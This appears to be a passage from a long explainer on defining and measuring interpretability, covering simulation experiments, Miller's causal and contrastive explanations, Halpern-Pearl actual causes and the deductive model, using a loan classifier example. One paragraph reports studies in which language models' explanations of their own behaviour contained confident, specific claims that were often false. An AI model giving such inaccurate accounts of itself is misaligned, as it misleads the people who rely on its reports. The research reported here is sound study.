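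Lipton thought that most people could simulate a linear model with 20 parameters, and that few would claim anyone could contemplate a thousand at once. Even 20 may be too many. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) asked people to work out the outputs of three types of model, before and after a change to the input. The researchers had planned to include a dataset with ten features, but cut the maximum to five because participants in the pilot studies took so long. Participants were doing a 20- to 30-minute online survey, so a professional with more time could presumably manage more.

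### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Doshi-Velez and Kim described two tasks that turn the definition into an experiment. In *forward simulation*, a person receives an explanation and an input and has to give the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. For example, a loan officer with the approval formula might have to say what happens to an applicant with a high income, a past default and a guarantor. (The classifier approves.)

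In *counterfactual simulation*, the person also sees the output and has to say what must change to produce a different one. For example, applicant A has a low income, a past default and no guarantor, and the person is asked which single change would get A approved. The answer is adding a guarantor, because with a higher income A would still have the default, and with a clean record A would still have the low income.

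Other researchers use "counterfactual simulation" for a different task, in which the experimenter changes the input and the person predicts the new output. This is usually easier than finding a change that produces a desired output, so scores on the two tasks are not comparable.

Either kind of score also needs a baseline. The loan classifier approves 10 of the 16 possible applicants, so an officer who always answers "approve" is right 62.5% of the time. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out a procedure that deals with this. The predictor first sees the original input, the model's answer to it and a changed input, and predicts the new answer. The predictor then does the same again with an explanation of the original answer added. If *P* is the predictor, the two predictions are

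*first prediction = P(input, answer, changed input)*

*second prediction = P(input, answer, explanation, changed input)*

Any improvement in people's predictions from the first step to the second comes from the explanation. Without the first step, an experimenter might credit the explanation with predictions people could have made from the original answer alone.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguished three levels of evaluating interpretability. The most demanding is *application-grounded* evaluation, in which people do their real work with the model. For example, doctors might diagnose patients, or loan officers might look for wrongful refusals, while the experimenter measures whether the explanations help. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted such experiments to include explanations written by people as a baseline.

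*Human-grounded* evaluation uses simplified tasks and usually lay participants, who are cheaper and easier to find than experts such as doctors. The tasks include forward simulation, counterfactual simulation, and choosing the better of two explanations.

*Functionally grounded* evaluation involves no people. The researcher measures some property of the model, such as the depth of a decision tree, and treats it as a proxy for interpretability. The size measures for rules in the previous section are proxies of this kind. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered a proxy most appropriate once experiments with people have validated it, but researchers often skip that step. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark of models that are supposed to be interpretable by design, caps the depth of standard decision trees to ensure that people can simulate them.

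### Experiments on reading rules

Early experiments mostly compared different ways of writing rules. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues tested several formats on users in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011). People did best with tables, according to *Visualizing Rule Sets* by Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021). Yuan and colleagues also describe a 2016 experiment in which Lakkaraju and colleagues compared rule sets with rule lists. People interpreted the rule sets more accurately and quickly, presumably because each line of a list depends on the lines before it.

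But no format is always best. Yuan and colleagues cite one experiment in which people who had to simulate investment strategies did better with trees than with tables, and another in which people did better with if-then-else text than with trees or tables. In the second, people had to work backwards from a given action to the conditions that led to it.

Lage and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), ran six experiments to test which of three kinds of complexity slow readers down, using rules about recipes and clinical decisions. Each additional line added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, and each newly defined concept added about six seconds. Repeating the same variable in several places had no clear effect.

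Surprisingly, readers in the experiments answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when new concepts were left implicit, with their conditions written out where needed. If the bank defines "creditworthy" as "high income and no past default" and shortens its approval formula to "creditworthy or guarantor", readers have to look up the definition. Doshi-Velez and Kim's clinician, who remembers autism and ADHD as one unit, already knows that concept and does not need to look it up.

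Lage and colleagues also found that people took between 9 and 21 seconds longer to work out whether a change to the input would alter the output than to do plain forward simulation. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) reports a separate, earlier set of experiments, in which complexity strongly affected response time but had much less effect on accuracy. People given harder rules mostly took longer but still got the answer. Kim and colleagues' word "efficiently" is worth keeping, because a definition that mentions only consistent prediction would miss most of these differences.

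A simulation test measures how a model is presented as well as the model itself. In their own experiment, Yuan and colleagues changed only the presentation of the rules. When they gave each feature its own column of conditions, people read the rules much faster and were no less accurate. Replacing the text of the conditions with small graphics helped less. A column layout is close to a table, which may be part of why tables did well in 2011.

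### Showing people the weights of a model

The largest of these experiments used a linear model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) recruited 3,800 participants for four experiments on apartment prices in New York. In the first, they randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. Four groups had the help of a model that used either two features (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and people saw either its weights or only its predictions. The fifth group had no model. The researchers chose the typical apartments so that the two models' rounded predictions agreed and only the presentation differed.

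After ten practice apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict for each new apartment, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the selling price. As the researchers had expected, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best. But people who saw the weights of the eight-feature model did worse than everyone else, including those who saw no weights. People who saw no weights had presumably picked up the general pattern from the practice apartments, while those who saw all eight weights had eight multiplications to do. So if interpretability is predictability, showing people the eight-feature model's weights made it less interpretable.

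Being better able to predict the model's output also did not bring people the expected benefits. The model was more accurate than the participants on typical apartments, so they would have benefited from following it. But people who saw the weights of the two-feature model followed it no more closely than people given the eight-feature model as a black box followed theirs.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both models added $350,000 per bathroom and made no adjustment for the odd combination, so their prediction was much too high. People who could see the weights corrected this error less than people who could not. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices at a tenth of the New York level, gave the same results.

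Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the apartment. In their fourth experiment, they told some participants that the apartment was unusual, and the difference between clear and hidden models almost disappeared. This supports their explanation, and a bank could give its staff similar warnings. Still, a bank that tested its loan officers only on forward simulation would not learn whether they could catch the model's mistakes.

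### Rules against weights

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) compared rules and weights directly in *Rules or Weights?*. They trained neural networks to classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous and wines as good or bad, from six features each. Their 340 participants received a decision tree or a set of linear weights that imitated the network, or a mixture of the two. The researchers selected test cases on which each explanation agreed with the network 90% of the time, so someone who followed it perfectly would score 90%, compared with 50% for guessing.

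On the mushroom data, people who could see the explanation correctly predicted 78.7% of outputs with rules and 65.6% with weights. When the explanation was hidden and people had to rely on memory, the rules group's accuracy fell to 63.9%, while the weights group did about as well as before. On the wine data, people working from memory did better with weights (72.3%) than with rules (63.9%). Bin Rawshan and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets partly to the less linear relationships in the mushroom data. Earlier comparisons of rules and weights had also produced conflicting results. A claim that people can predict a model should therefore specify the data and whether people can see the explanation when they predict.

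Participants then had to change one feature so that the network gave the other output. For wine, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with rules. People with rules tended to make smaller changes, probably just enough to cross a threshold they remembered from the tree, but the network's boundary was often somewhere else. Some of them may therefore have failed because the explanation was inaccurate, not because they didn't understand it.

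The study excluded another 300 people who failed the comprehension questions at the start, so the general public would probably score lower. It compared trees two and three levels deep, and linear models with three and six weights, and found no significant effect of complexity. This range is narrow, but the result does not support the practice of treating a slightly shallower tree as more interpretable.

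To study how people arrived at their answers, the researchers also asked 24 students to think aloud, identified seven strategies, and built a computer simulation of a participant choosing among them. For wine, the simulated participant predicted correctly 48.1% of the time using rough mental arithmetic with the weights, about the same as guessing, and 73.3% of the time using a general sense of how the features contributed. For mushrooms, where the numbers were smaller, arithmetic did better, at 62.7% against 52.8%. These estimates come from a simulation, but they suggest that people who predict a model well often haven't done the step-by-step calculation that Lipton's standard requires.

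### Language models as predictors

Several studies from 2026 apply the same tests to language models' explanations of their own answers. Some replace the human predictor, wholly or partly, with another language model. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both people and language models as predictors, first without the explanation and then with it.

The five predictors in *Would this change your answer?* (2026) were all language models, ranging from the small Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8. They read a transcript of another model's behaviour and predicted what would change it. The model's ordinary explanation of its behaviour did not help them. Explanations from versions trained to explain themselves helped the weak predictors. But strong predictors were less accurate with these explanations than with the transcript alone, because the explanations contained confident,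 specific claims that were often false.

Replacing people with language models makes these experiments much cheaper, but the definition depends on what a human can predict. If the same explanation helps one language model and misleads another, researchers cannot assume either result holds for people. They would first have to check a language-model predictor against human participants on the same task, as Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted researchers to validate a proxy.

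### Correct predictions without understanding

A person may predict a model's decisions using a rule of thumb that has little to do with how the model works. Suppose guarantors have to sign several extra forms, so applicants with a guarantor have thicker files. A loan officer who notices only that thick files get approved will correctly predict the decision for 14 of the 16 possible applicants. Counterfactual simulation would expose the mistake if the officer advised applicant A to add more paper to the file.

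*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 200 people that looked for this gap. The researchers showed participants jagged curves and told them that an AI sorted the curves into two classes. The class depended on one short stretch, which contained either a peak or a valley. A coloured overlay, or heat map, marked the stretch that had supposedly decided the class, but did not show what to look for there. In some groups the researchers shifted the heat map so that it covered only part of the right place. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the class of 20 more. Afterwards they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

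| Overlap of heat map with the right place | Correct predictions (mean) | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

With a fully correct heat map, 23 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 curves correctly, whereas guessing would average 10. Of those 23, 12 named the right pattern, nine named a wrong one, and two reported no pattern. Baer and colleagues caution that some may have learned the pattern but been unable to put it into words, since the shapes were abstract and the answers short. That could explain the two who reported no pattern, but it is a less convincing explanation for the nine who named a wrong one.

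People's own opinions of whether they understood the AI were no better a guide. In the two groups with the least accurate heat maps, where predictions were close to chance, 40% and 37% of participants agreed that they understood how it worked, compared with 59% in the group with correct heat maps. Experimenters testing whether people understand a model therefore have reason to ask them to predict what it will do, but should also ask them to describe the rule they are using.

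A person may follow a model's actual rules without understanding what they do together. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) gives the example of a decision tree that has to separate points on either side of the line *y = x*. Such a tree tests only one coordinate at a time, so it breaks a simple comparison of *x* and *y* into many if-then-else rules.

For example, suppose a bank approves loan applicants whose savings exceed their debts, and both are whole numbers of thousands from 1 to 8. A decision tree with 15 endpoints can find the amount of the debts with three yes/no questions and then ask whether the savings are higher. A reader who follows the tree will correctly predict the decision for all 64 combinations of savings and debts, but may never notice that the bank is just comparing the two. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* says such rules are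 as informative to a human as the weights in a neural network. This is an exaggeration for a small tree, because the reader can at least use it to predict decisions. But predicting every decision correctly would not show that the reader had understood the policy.

### Understanding without being able to predict

People can also name the pattern a model looks for without predicting its outputs reliably. In Baer and colleagues' group with 85% overlap, 17 people named the right pattern, but 9 of them predicted fewer than 16 of the 20 curves correctly. They may have known that the AI looked for peaks and valleys but been misled about where to look. Some may have mentioned peaks without understanding the rule.

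A clearer example is a bank's model that approves any applicant whose income is above the average income of its 10,000 existing customers. Anyone can understand this rule, but nobody could add up 10,000 incomes by hand in reasonable time. A person given the list of incomes would have to guess whether the model would approve an applicant whose income was close to the average. The model is therefore not transparent by Lipton's standard of simulatability, though it would meet his weaker standard of decomposability, since every input and every step has a plain meaning.

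An experimenter could let people use a calculator or a spreadsheet, but would then have to say which tools are allowed, because anyone with a copy of a neural network can predict its outputs perfectly by running it. The experimenter could also give credit for approximate answers, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did when they measured how far each guess was, in dollars, from the model's prediction. Or the experimenter could ask easier questions, such as whether a higher income could ever turn an approval into a refusal. People who understand the bank's policy would answer that correctly without doing any arithmetic.

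People could also explain a decision after the fact, even if they could not have predicted it. If the bank tells a rejected applicant that the average income is $41,000 and that the applicant's is $35,000, the applicant knows why the model refused.

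## What does it mean to understand the cause of a decision?

The rejected applicant could not have predicted the refusal but does know its cause. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, defined interpretability by this kind of knowledge, as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision". He uses "decision" for any output of an AI system, such as a refused loan or the label on a picture. Because the definition refers to an observer, the same refusal may be clear to a loan officer but not to an applicant.

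Miller surveyed more than 250 publications, mostly from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, on how people explain things to each other. He limited his account to *everyday* explanations, which tell someone why a particular event happened, and included scientific explanations of general relationships only where they help with everyday ones. He did this because, according to earlier research, users lose trust in a system when they cannot understand something specific it did. In Miller's sense, then, a person may understand why the bank refused applicant A and know almost nothing about how it treats anyone else.

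He also distinguished an explanation from a *justification*, which gives reasons why a decision is good without necessarily describing how the system reached it. If the bank told A that people who have defaulted once often default again, it would be justifying its policy without telling A what led to the refusal.

### From operations to causes

Miller credits his definition to Biran and Cotton's short survey, *Explanation and justification in machine learning* (2017). But *Explain To Decide* (2023) quotes them as calling systems interpretable if "their operations can be understood by a human", which doesn't mention causes. It also describes Miller's definition as an adaptation, so the emphasis on causes seems to be Miller's.

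To understand a model's operations, a person might have to follow its arithmetic, which is close to what Lipton calls transparency. Understanding the cause of one decision can take much less. A can learn that a guarantor would have changed the outcome, even if A doesn't know whether the bank uses one line of code or a neural network. A technician could check every multiplication in the network and still be unable to tell A which facts made the difference.

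*Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) also describes interpretation as understanding the cause of a system's decision, but adds that people must be able to use the information. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses "explainability" for explanations aimed at ordinary people and "interpretability", in a narrower sense, for those aimed at theorists. By those definitions, Miller's survey is mostly about explainability, though Miller himself treats the two words as synonyms.

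### What counts as a cause

Miller starts from counterfactual dependence: one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. He reports an experiment in which Gerstenberg and colleagues tracked people's eyes while they judged whether one ball had caused another to go through a gate. People looked along the path the second ball would have taken without the collision, so they seem to imagine the alternative, at least for simple physical events. Philosophers have other theories, such as the theory that a cause transfers energy to its effect, but counterfactual dependence is convenient for a classifier because anyone with access to the classifier can change an input and see whether the output changes.

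Under what lawyers call the "but-for" test, something is a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test fails when a backup cause would have produced the same outcome. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives a well-known example. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later, so her throw fails the test even though it broke the bottle.

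Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl therefore developed a more careful definition of an *actual cause*, meaning the cause of one particular event. (A general claim such as "smoking causes lung cancer" needs a different definition.) Miller recommends theirs to AI researchers and states its three conditions informally. A set of facts is an actual cause of an event if:

1. the facts are true and the event happened;
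2. the event would not have happened if those facts had been different in some way;
3. the set includes nothing unnecessary.

The third condition keeps irrelevant details out of a cause. Halpern notes that without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

### The causes of applicant A's refusal

Applicant A has a low income, a past default, no guarantor and long employment. To find the causes of the refusal, we can change these facts and see what the loan classifier does:

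| Change to A's record | Output |
|---|---|
| none | refuse |
| add a guarantor | approve |
| raise the income | refuse |
| remove the default | refuse |
| raise the income and remove the default | approve |
| shorten the employment | refuse |

The lack of a guarantor is one cause, since changing that fact alone reverses the decision. The low income and the past default together are another. Neither is a cause by itself, because either one is enough to keep A from qualifying without a guarantor. "No guarantor and low income" is not a cause, because adding a guarantor reverses the decision without any change in income. Length of employment is not part of any cause.

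This answer follows from Miller's informal conditions, but not from every formal version of the definition. Halpern's example is a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match would have started, when in fact both occurred. Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, the lightning is a cause by itself, because we can imagine that nobody dropped the match, and then the fire would have depended on the lightning. By the same reasoning, A's low income would be a cause by itself. Under the 2015 version, we can hold other facts fixed only at their actual values, so only the lightning and the match together are a cause, and each is *part* of it. Miller's survey cites the 2005 version, but he adopted the 2015 one in its formal sequel, *Contrastive Explanation* (2018).

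Halpern thinks people can show that such a definition is useful, but can't prove that it is right. For A, the 2015 version seems more useful. An applicant who is told that low income caused the refusal may find a better-paid job, apply again and be refused again.

The causes can also depend on how the bank computes the output. The rule list from earlier refuses A at its second line, because of the default, and never checks A's income. The default is like Suzy's rock in the story of the rocks, and the low income is like Billy's. Halpern gets the right answer in that story by adding variables for whose rock hit the bottle, and we can likewise add variables for which line refused A. If we then remove the default while holding fixed that the last line did not refuse A, A is no longer refused. So the default alone becomes a cause, and the income is no longer part of one.

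Two programs with the same 16 outputs can therefore give different causes for the same refusal. Halpern regards this dependence on the mechanism as a feature, because including the mechanism in the model suggests that we care about it. An engineer who wants to know which line refused A cares about the mechanism. The simpler analysis is more useful to A, who wants the loan, because the last line would actually refuse A if the default were gone.

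### Why a list of causes is not an explanation

Miller calls finding the causes of an event *attribution*. To explain the event, someone must also select some of those causes and convey them to another person. He argues that a system that extracts and displays a chain of causes has not necessarily explained anything, although a user may be able to build an explanation from the display.

The distinction hardly matters for A, because both causes fit into one sentence. Usually there are far more causes. Miller mentions a psychologist's diagram of a story about a fatal car accident. The story is only a few paragraphs long, but the diagram has over 20 events and 30 causes.

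The heat maps in Baer and colleagues' experiment were also attributions. Even a fully correct map showed only where the cause was, and most participants could not name the pattern there.

Miller thought that most research on explainable AI stopped at attribution and relied on the researchers' own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. In *Explainable AI* (2017), he and his colleagues had checked a workshop's reading list for signs of social science and found that the papers rarely built on it. They called that small survey "merely illustrative". *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) discussed whether the explanations that researchers produce are useful to the people the decisions affect.

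Miller concluded from his larger survey that human explanations are contrastive, social, selected from a larger set of causes, and more effective when they cite causes than when they cite probabilities.

### Facts and foils

Most authors in Miller's survey hold that when people ask why something happened, they are asking why it happened *rather than* something else. The philosopher Peter Lipton (not the Lipton who wrote about transparency) called what happened the *fact* and the alternative the *foil*. The foil is often unstated. Someone who asks why Elizabeth opened the door may mean "rather than leave it closed", in which case "she was hot" is a good answer. If they mean "rather than turn on the air conditioning", it is a bad answer, because being hot would explain either action.

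Miller illustrates this with an imaginary program that classifies pictures of arthropods by a few simplified features:

| Type | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

Suppose the program labels a picture "beetle". If a user asks why it is a beetle rather than a spider, the program can answer that the animal has six legs and a spider has eight. If the user asks why it is a beetle rather than a fly, the number of legs is irrelevant because flies also have six, but the program can answer that the animal has two eyes and a fly has five. A full account of the decision would have to cover all five features, but each contrastive question needs only one.

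Under Peter Lipton's *Difference Condition*, such an answer must cite a cause of the fact that has no corresponding event in the history of the foil's non-occurrence. Miller's formal version pairs the two sides, so the answer to the question about the fly is "two eyes, five eyes". Contrastive explanations can be easier to give as well as shorter. A program with access only to the number of wings could not give all the causes of the label "bee", but it could still correctly answer "why a bee rather than a fly?".

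A short contrastive answer can also mislead. In Miller's formal version, the program outputs "unknown" for any combination that is not in the table. Changing the beetle's eyes from two to five would change the output to "fly", but changing its legs from six to eight would give "unknown". The output would be "spider" only if the legs, eyes, compound eyes and wings all changed. So a user who hears "because it has six legs" would be wrong to infer that eight legs would have been enough.

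Foils are less helpful for the loan classifier because it has only two outputs. "Why refuse rather than approve?" is the same question as "why refuse rather than not refuse?", and Peter Lipton argued that answering a question of that form requires giving all the causes. Comparing A with another applicant narrows the answer more. B was approved without a guarantor, so the relevant difference is that B has both a high income and a clean record. C was approved despite a low income, and differs from A in having a guarantor and no past default. Removing A's default would not change the decision, so the relevant difference is the guarantor.

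Miller calls an outcome such as B's approval a *surrogate*, because it happened in another case, whereas a foil is only imagined. He cites a study in which intensive-care doctors wanted to look at earlier patients with similar symptoms but not necessarily the same diagnosis. When he wrote, he knew of no AI method that answered such questions. He also complained that most methods for answering "why not?" only found an alternative input that would change the output, without pointing out the difference between fact and foil.

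The evidence that people explain by contrast is fairly good. In an experiment by Chin-Parker and Cantelon, people asked to explain why robots belonged to a category picked out the features that set the categories apart, while people asked only to describe the robots listed significantly more features. Lim and Dey found that "why not?" was a common question among users of software that adapts to its surroundings.

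### Choosing among the causes

Miller's second finding is that people rarely expect a complete list of causes, and that fairly consistent biases influence which causes they choose. For example, contrasting a beetle with a spider gives four differences, but people would probably mention only one or two.

One such bias is to favour abnormal causes. When the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, faulty seals and oxygen in the air were both necessary for the explosion, but people cite the seals because oxygen is present at every launch. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, added a theory of what is normal to the formal definition for a similar reason. Under earlier versions of the definition, if a bodyguard puts an antidote into coffee that nobody has poisoned, the antidote counts as a cause of the drinker's survival.

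People also prefer causes that someone could have controlled. Girotto and colleagues gave participants a story in which Mr Bianchi comes home late and finds his wife unconscious, and she later dies. Traffic and other accidents delayed him, but he also chose to stop at a bar. When asked what they would undo, participants overwhelmingly picked the stop at the bar, wherever it came in the sequence.

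These preferences can conflict. Chockler and Halpern measure a fact's responsibility for an outcome as

*1 ÷ (N + 1)*

where *N* is the smallest number of other facts that must change before this one makes a difference. For A's refusal, the lack of a guarantor scores 1, because nothing else has to change. The low income and the default score 1/2 each, since one matters only if the other changes. Employment scores 0. Gerstenberg and Lagnado found that this measure predicted how people shared out responsibility in a team game better than two simpler models did.

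By this measure the bank should tell A about the guarantor. But if few applicants have a guarantor, lacking one is normal and a past default is unusual, so a loan officer who follows the preference for abnormal causes would cite the past default. That answer would sound natural but leave out the only single change that would have changed the decision. Miller describes selection as biased, and imitating the bias here would hurt the applicant.

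There is also evidence that people benefit from hearing more causes than they would choose. Kulesza and colleagues varied how accurate and how complete the explanations of a song recommender were. People understood the system best when the explanations were both accurate and complete, although these took more effort. They liked accurate but incomplete explanations least and asked for more clarification when given them. Kulesza and colleagues still warned designers against overwhelming people, so Miller's finding supports shortening very long lists of causes, but it is a less convincing reason to cut three causes to one.

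### Causes and probabilities

Miller's third finding is that citing a cause explains more effectively than citing a statistical relationship. A student who asks why she got 50% in an exam will not be satisfied to hear that most students got about 50%. Miller states this finding as "probabilities probably don't matter", but adds that the truth and likelihood of an explanation do matter.

The bank could tell A that it refuses 75% of applicants without a guarantor (6 of the 8 possible ones). This is true, but A would not learn why A is not among the other 25%. The bank could explain that by telling A, "You have no guarantor, and you have neither a high income nor a clean record."

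Statistics can be a good answer when the question is how a program learned a rule. Miller's imaginary arthropod program is also asked how it knows that spiders have eight legs. It answers that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data had the label "spider". This pattern is the cause because it led the program to learn the rule.

Psychological evidence is mixed on how much people care about probability when they choose an explanation. Lombrozo asked people to explain a patient's symptoms either by one disease or by several separate ones. Without information about how common the diseases were, people chose the single disease. When she provided figures that made the combination more likely, they still favoured the single disease, but less strongly. The preference weakened further when she gave them the combined probability directly. So people may seem indifferent to probability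 partly because they find it hard to calculate. A system that does the calculation for its users could reduce the problem.

### Explanation as conversation

The fourth finding is that an explanation is part of an exchange between two people, and depends on what the explainer thinks the other person already knows. Slugoski and colleagues gave participants a police report about George, who had assaulted someone after a school fight, and asked them to explain the assault to another person. Participants chose causes they thought the other person had not heard about. If A knows about the default but has never heard of guarantors, the bank should presumably mention them.

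Miller relies here on the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation, which include being truthful, being relevant and giving no more information than the listener needs. Unneeded information can distort the listener's judgment. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student called David. Some learned only how many hours he studied each week (either 3 or 31), while others also received irrelevant facts about him. The irrelevant facts made the predictions less extreme in both cases. When participants in a later study learned that the facts had been picked at random, the effect disappeared, so people had apparently assumed they were told the facts for a reason. A letter to A that mentions long employment could mislead in the same way, even if everything in it is true.

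In a conversation, the explainer can also check whether the explanation worked. Miller describes Douglas Walton's proposal that explainers should test their listeners with new questions, because a listener can repeat an explanation without understanding it. The bank might ask A whether removing the default would have been enough. If A says yes, A has not understood the cause. Miller's definition does not specify a test, and such questions could serve as one. Answering them is a form of counterfactual simulation, so in practice the test for understanding a cause overlaps with tests of whether someone can predict a model's output.

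### Questions without a foil

Van Bouwel and Weber don't accept that all why-questions are contrastive. They distinguish contrastive questions, which people typically ask when something surprises them, from *plain-fact* questions, which people ask out of curiosity about how a fact fits into the world. Answering a plain-fact question requires an unbroken chain of causes. A regulator who asks the bank why it refused A may want such a chain, with no particular alternative in mind.

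One reply is that the question has an unstated foil, which the explainer can take to be the normal case. When a program has diagnosed a patient with glaucoma, Miller suggests comparing the patient with typical people who do not have it. This works well for the patient but seems forced for the regulator, who meant the question literally and would get an incomplete answer.

Dennis Temple made a different objection. "Why P rather than Q?" presupposes that P happened and Q did not, so he thought it was just the ordinary question "why P and not Q?" Peter Lipton replied that the two questions need different answers. Explaining why a barn burned down *and* did not stay standing would require mentioning the oxygen, the dry hay and everything else that contributed. Someone who asks why it burned down *rather than* staying standing like other barns only wants to hear about the cigarette. The example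 of the program that has only the number of wings supports Lipton, since the program can answer a "rather than" question without information about all the causes.

Miller's definition holds whether or not people want contrastive explanations, because it requires an observer to understand the cause of a decision and does not mention foils. If some people want the whole chain of causes, contrastive explanations are the wrong kind for them.

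### Persuasive explanations

More seriously, people may accept a false explanation. In his survey, Miller noted that the person explaining may want to gain trust, while the person listening wants to understand. He allowed that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better if the aim is to get someone to act well. His own definition does not support this, because if the bank falsely convinces A that short employment caused the refusal, A is satisfied but does not understand the cause.

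The findings about what people prefer therefore cannot replace a check that the stated cause is real. Miller would reply that truth is necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation, as he says in discussing the Challenger. On that view, a designer should first find the actual causes and then use those findings to choose among them. A bank could still manipulate people by choosing the true cause that makes it look best.

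Miller later became more worried about persuasion. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) reviewed evidence that many people ignore explanations, and that those who read them can become overconfident, even when the explanations contain no useful information. In two experiments, people given explanations still followed wrong recommendations, and in some cases followed them more. Miller now described contrastive explanation as a way to persuade people to accept a machine's recommendation, because it presents only the evidence for the recommendation and against the alternatives.

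### From people to machines

Most of the evidence in Miller's survey comes from people explaining human behaviour or everyday events to one another, so it may not all apply to classifiers. People explain a deliberate act by the beliefs and desires of the person who performed it. The loan classifier presumably has neither, so "the bank's computer did not trust you" would be false, even though it is a familiar kind of explanation.

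Miller argues that people will expect human-like explanations from machines because they readily attribute human traits to them. Viewers of a 1944 film by Heider and Simmel even described two triangles and a circle moving around a screen as having intentions, emotions and personalities. But this only shows what users are likely to expect, and a designer who satisfies that expectation may give them a wrong idea of how the system works.

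The findings about contrast and relevance carry over more easily. They do not depend on anyone's intentions, and some of the evidence for them concerns robots, shuttles and categories of animal. They also describe the listener, who is still a person when the explainer is a machine. Miller acknowledged that designers could not use his findings in every application and that the models of human explanation would need refinement. Explaining a classifier also raises the question of whether to cite causes inside the model or in the world, which rarely comes up in conversation.

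In his 2023 review of tests with AI systems, Miller cites several studies in which explanations had little effect on people's decisions, including Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments with apartment prices, and three that found some benefit. Few of these experiments test any of the four findings separately, so they cannot show which finding fails to apply to AI systems. They do show that an explanation may state real causes without helping the person who receives it.

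### Evidence for and against

Miller responded to these results by proposing *evaluative AI*, which he explains by comparing two advisers. Bluster always says what to do and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. When Miller described them during a talk, only three people out of more than 100 preferred Bluster. This is weak evidence because the names and descriptions favour Prudence, and people may not make better decisions with the adviser they prefer. In an experiment that Miller cites, people had to make their own decision before they saw the AI's recommendation. This slightly reduced their reliance on wrong recommendations, but they liked it least of the methods tested.

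The proposal also changes what the user is trying to explain. With ordinary explainable AI, a doctor sees a diagnosis and tries to work out what caused the program to give it. With evaluative AI, the doctor tries to work out what caused the patient's symptoms, considering several diseases and getting evidence for and against each. Miller still wants people to understand how and why a tool works and when it fails, but this is only one of his six criteria for good decision support.

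Researchers have begun to build such tools. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents software that shows users the evidence in an image for and against different skin cancer diagnoses. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a long-running case study in medicine, warns that the approach takes more mental effort and that decision makers may prefer a simple recommendation. Miller recommends it only for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, when a person is accountable and has time to explore the options.

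A loan officer with a difficult application might fit that description, but Applicant A does not, because A only receives the decision and doesn't make it. A's question is still what caused the refusal, as in Miller's 2018 definition.

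## Do rules and causes give the same explanation of a decision?

The bank could explain its refusal to applicant A with a rule, that it refuses everyone who has a past default and no guarantor, or with a cause, that A would have got the loan with a guarantor. Both explanations are true of the loan classifier, but A would learn different things from them. A can see from the rule why the refusal was certain, but may wrongly conclude that a clean record would have been enough. The cause shows A what to do next, but not how the bank treats anyone else. Philosophers of science argued over a similar choice for decades, and computer scientists have since worked out exactly how the two kinds of explanation relate for classifiers.

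### Explanation as deduction

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, held that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and the particular conditions in which it happened. Their first example was a mercury thermometer placed in hot water. The mercury drops for a moment and then rises. The laws are that glass and mercury expand when they get warmer, that mercury expands much more, and that glass conducts heat slowly. It follows that the tube widens first, which makes the mercury drop, and then the mercury expands and rises.

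Hempel and Oppenheim set four requirements for explaining an event. The event must follow logically from the premises, the deduction must need at least one law, the premises must be testable, and they must be true. Anyone who had such an explanation before the event could have predicted it, so Hempel and Oppenheim thought explanation and prediction had the same logical form.

The bank's rule explains A's refusal in this way:

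*Law: the bank refuses every applicant with a past default and no guarantor.*

*Conditions: A has a past default and no guarantor.*

*Conclusion: the bank refuses A.*

Laws are easier to identify for a classifier than in most sciences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* repeats Hempel's example of a statement that is not a law: all members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald. Even if true, this does not explain why any member is bald. Philosophers have never agreed on what separates such coincidences from laws. Everyone the bank approved last year might also have had long employment by coincidence, but the bank can check by running the classifier on all 16 possible applicants.

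### Deductions that do not explain

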